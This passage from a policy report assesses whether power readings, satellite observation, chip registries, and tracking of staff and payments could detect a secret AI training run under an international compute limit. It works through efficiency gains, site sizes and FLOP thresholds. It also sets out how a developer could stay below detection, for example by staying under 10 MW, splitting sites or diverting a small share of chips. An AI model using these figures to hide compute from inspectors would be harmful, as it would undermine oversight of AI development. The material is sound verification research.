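According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026), developers rarely disclose which chips they have, and the estimates involve some guesswork, especially for Google and Meta. The figure for Anthropic has some outside support from an internal OpenAI memo, which put Anthropic at 1.4 GW, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

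The last column is unrealistic for companies that grow this fast. Some outside forecasters expect OpenAI and Anthropic each to have 5 to 6 GW by the end of 2026. At that size, either company would still draw 500 to 600 MW after a tenfold gain in efficiency and 50 to 60 MW after a hundredfold gain.

However, these totals cover many locations, while utilities and satellites observe one site at a time. Epoch AI lists 99 AI data centres with a combined facility capacity of 20.4 GW, or about 206 MW each on average. If the owners bought no more chips, a tenfold gain would reduce the average to 21 MW and a hundredfold gain to 2 MW. The largest, Colossus 2, has 1,246 MW of computing equipment, which a hundredfold gain would reduce to about 12 MW. A developer with a large fleet therefore stays visible only if it offsets at least part of the gain by buying more chips or keeps its computers at a few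 large sites.

Observers who find a fleet of AI chips by its power use still don't know what the chips are doing. A 130 MW run would be about 7% of OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025, and the load would look much the same if those chips were answering users' questions. AI data centres typically draw 60–80% of their capacity on average, so ordinary changes in use could easily hide a run of that size. An inspector checking compliance with a ban on large runs would know which sites to visit, but would have to look inside them to tell whether a run was under way.

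#### Experiments for a secret run

A secret developer would not need to run models for the public, but it would probably need to experiment. If the reference run were its only final run in a year and took the same share of computing as final runs did at the three companies, all its research together would draw an average of 160 to 370 MW over that year. With a hundredfold efficiency gain, the average would be 1.6 to 3.7 MW, compared with 1.3 MW for the final run alone. The site would be somewhat easier to find, but its power use would still be below the 10 MW at which the satellite test stopped working. The developer could also run its experiments openly in an ordinary data centre and hide only the final run.

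It might also need fewer experiments. Denain and Wu point out that a company behind the frontier can learn from others what works and skip some of the costly exploration. MiniMax's higher share fits that idea, and Anthropic has accused the company of collecting over 13 million exchanges with Claude to train its own models. Z.ai is also behind the frontier, but its share is close to OpenAI's. The estimates cover only three companies and have wide error margins, so they can't show whether companies behind the frontier generally need fewer experiments.

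### Chips, staff and purchases

Other evidence can reveal a site whose power use looks normal. The most promising is a record of who has the chips. Of the eight proposals Koopmanschap and Barten compared, seven include a registry of chip locations and only five include power monitoring.

Few companies can make these chips, which makes them easier to track. TSMC in Taiwan fabricates almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging that joins them to their memory. Three firms make that memory, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory through testing and packaging to a monitored site. If that failed, governments could halt production at the few plants involved. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that such tracking doesn't stop working at any particular cluster size, because inspectors account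 for each chip individually.

#### What the records show today

Public records of AI chips are incomplete. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. Much of the rest belongs to smaller cloud companies, government-backed projects, businesses and research institutes. Epoch AI builds its ownership figures from company earnings, analysts' reports and news stories, and often can't tell which building the chips are in. Chip makers count a sale when the hardware reaches their immediate customer, which may be a server assembler, so a sale can appear in the records weeks or months before the chips are installed.

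Epoch AI estimates smuggled chips separately from official sales to China. Its *Geopolitics of AI* page describes a database, launched in October 2026, that uses customs records to estimate how many AI chips each country has. National totals could show that a country has more chips than its known data centres hold, but they would not show inspectors where the missing chips are.

#### Faster chips are also fewer chips

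Higher efficiency can make chip records less useful for detecting a training run, as it does power readings, but only if each chip gets faster. A run on very fast chips would need few of them and little power, so there would be little to trace or measure. If chips used less power but were no faster, a run would need as many as it does today, and the servers would still draw tens of megawatts unless the manufacturer redesigned the servers.

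Epoch counted some 20 million AI chips, so a thief or smuggler who wanted the reference run's 103,000 H100s would have to divert about one chip in 200. If chips became 100 times faster, the run would need only 1,030 of them, or about one in 20,000 if the world still had 20 million. Koopmanschap and Barten accept that stealing chips in transit gets easier as fewer are needed. A registry would have to be almost perfect to rule out a loss that small, though inspectors might notice some 130 missing eight-chip servers if each had a serial number and a known address.

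An agreement could rely on power readings to detect old chips and a registry to track new ones. The chips that nobody can account for now have today's efficiency, so 103,000 hidden H100s would still draw about 130 MW on average. More efficient chips don't exist yet, so governments could register them from the first one made. Better algorithms make power readings less effective for old chips, because they let a small cluster do what once took a large one.

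The registry would also have to cover the right products. Koopmanschap and Barten consider only specialised AI chips, not consumer graphics cards. They warn that falling requirements and better ways to train over slow links could make consumer hardware usable for training. Analog or optical chips might also go unregistered if the agreement defined AI chips by today's designs. In principle, a small secret factory could supply such hardware, although Koopmanschap and Barten expect it to be easier to find than the computing site it supplied.

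#### People and money

Even with more efficient chips, a secret project would still need researchers, any of whom could report it or be noticed when they stop publishing. Two of the eight proposals are to monitor where AI researchers work, and two are to use financial intelligence to look for suspicious payments. Seismic sensors would be most useful for detecting underground sites, though the operator could dampen the vibrations.

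None of this shows how often the search would succeed. Koopmanschap and Barten assess only whether the measures are technically possible, and they note that commercial secrecy, law and national sovereignty may prevent a government from using them. Persuading a rival state to open its companies' sales records may be harder than photographing its power stations. Evidence other than power use can reveal a site, but it depends much more on cooperation or luck.

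### What power could still reveal

The case that detection by power fails is strongest for strict limits on training compute. Koopmanschap and Barten list four proposals that would ban training above a fixed number of FLOP: one at 10^24, one at 10^25 and two at 10^27. At the reference run's 2.2 pJ per FLOP, a 100-day run exactly at each limit would draw the following average power, calculated from these figures.

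| Limit in FLOP | Today's hardware | 10× more efficient | 100× more efficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 250 kW | 25 kW | 2.5 kW |
| 10^25 | 2.5 MW | 250 kW | 25 kW |
| 10^27 | 250 MW | 25 MW | 2.5 MW |

A small violation of the strictest limit can already escape notice, because it would draw only about as much power as two mid-sized supermarkets. After a hundredfold efficiency gain, even a limit of 10^27 FLOP becomes hard to enforce by monitoring power. Limits will probably also have to come down over time, because better algorithms let developers reach dangerous capabilities with less compute. Electricity data is therefore unlikely to help much in detecting a small, secret and patient project.

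Detection by power is most likely to keep working for companies at the frontier. They want the largest run they can afford, need several times as much computing for research and products as for the run itself, and have doubled or tripled their power use each year even as hardware improved. A tenfold gain would not hide these companies unless they stopped growing, and they would have to give up much of their business to get below 10 MW. But detection would become harder if a developer split its fleet into many small sites, or if growth stalled before a hundredfold gain arrived.

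Power readings would also be useful after inspectors had found a site. Several of the proposals include meters on the servers or cables inside a declared data centre, alongside cameras and repeat runs of the declared work. An inspector there would know which chips were installed and how much energy each operation took, so more efficient chips would not cause the hundredfold error they could cause in an estimate made from outside. If the readings didn't match the declared work, the inspector could ask the operator for an explanation or have the power cut until it gave one.
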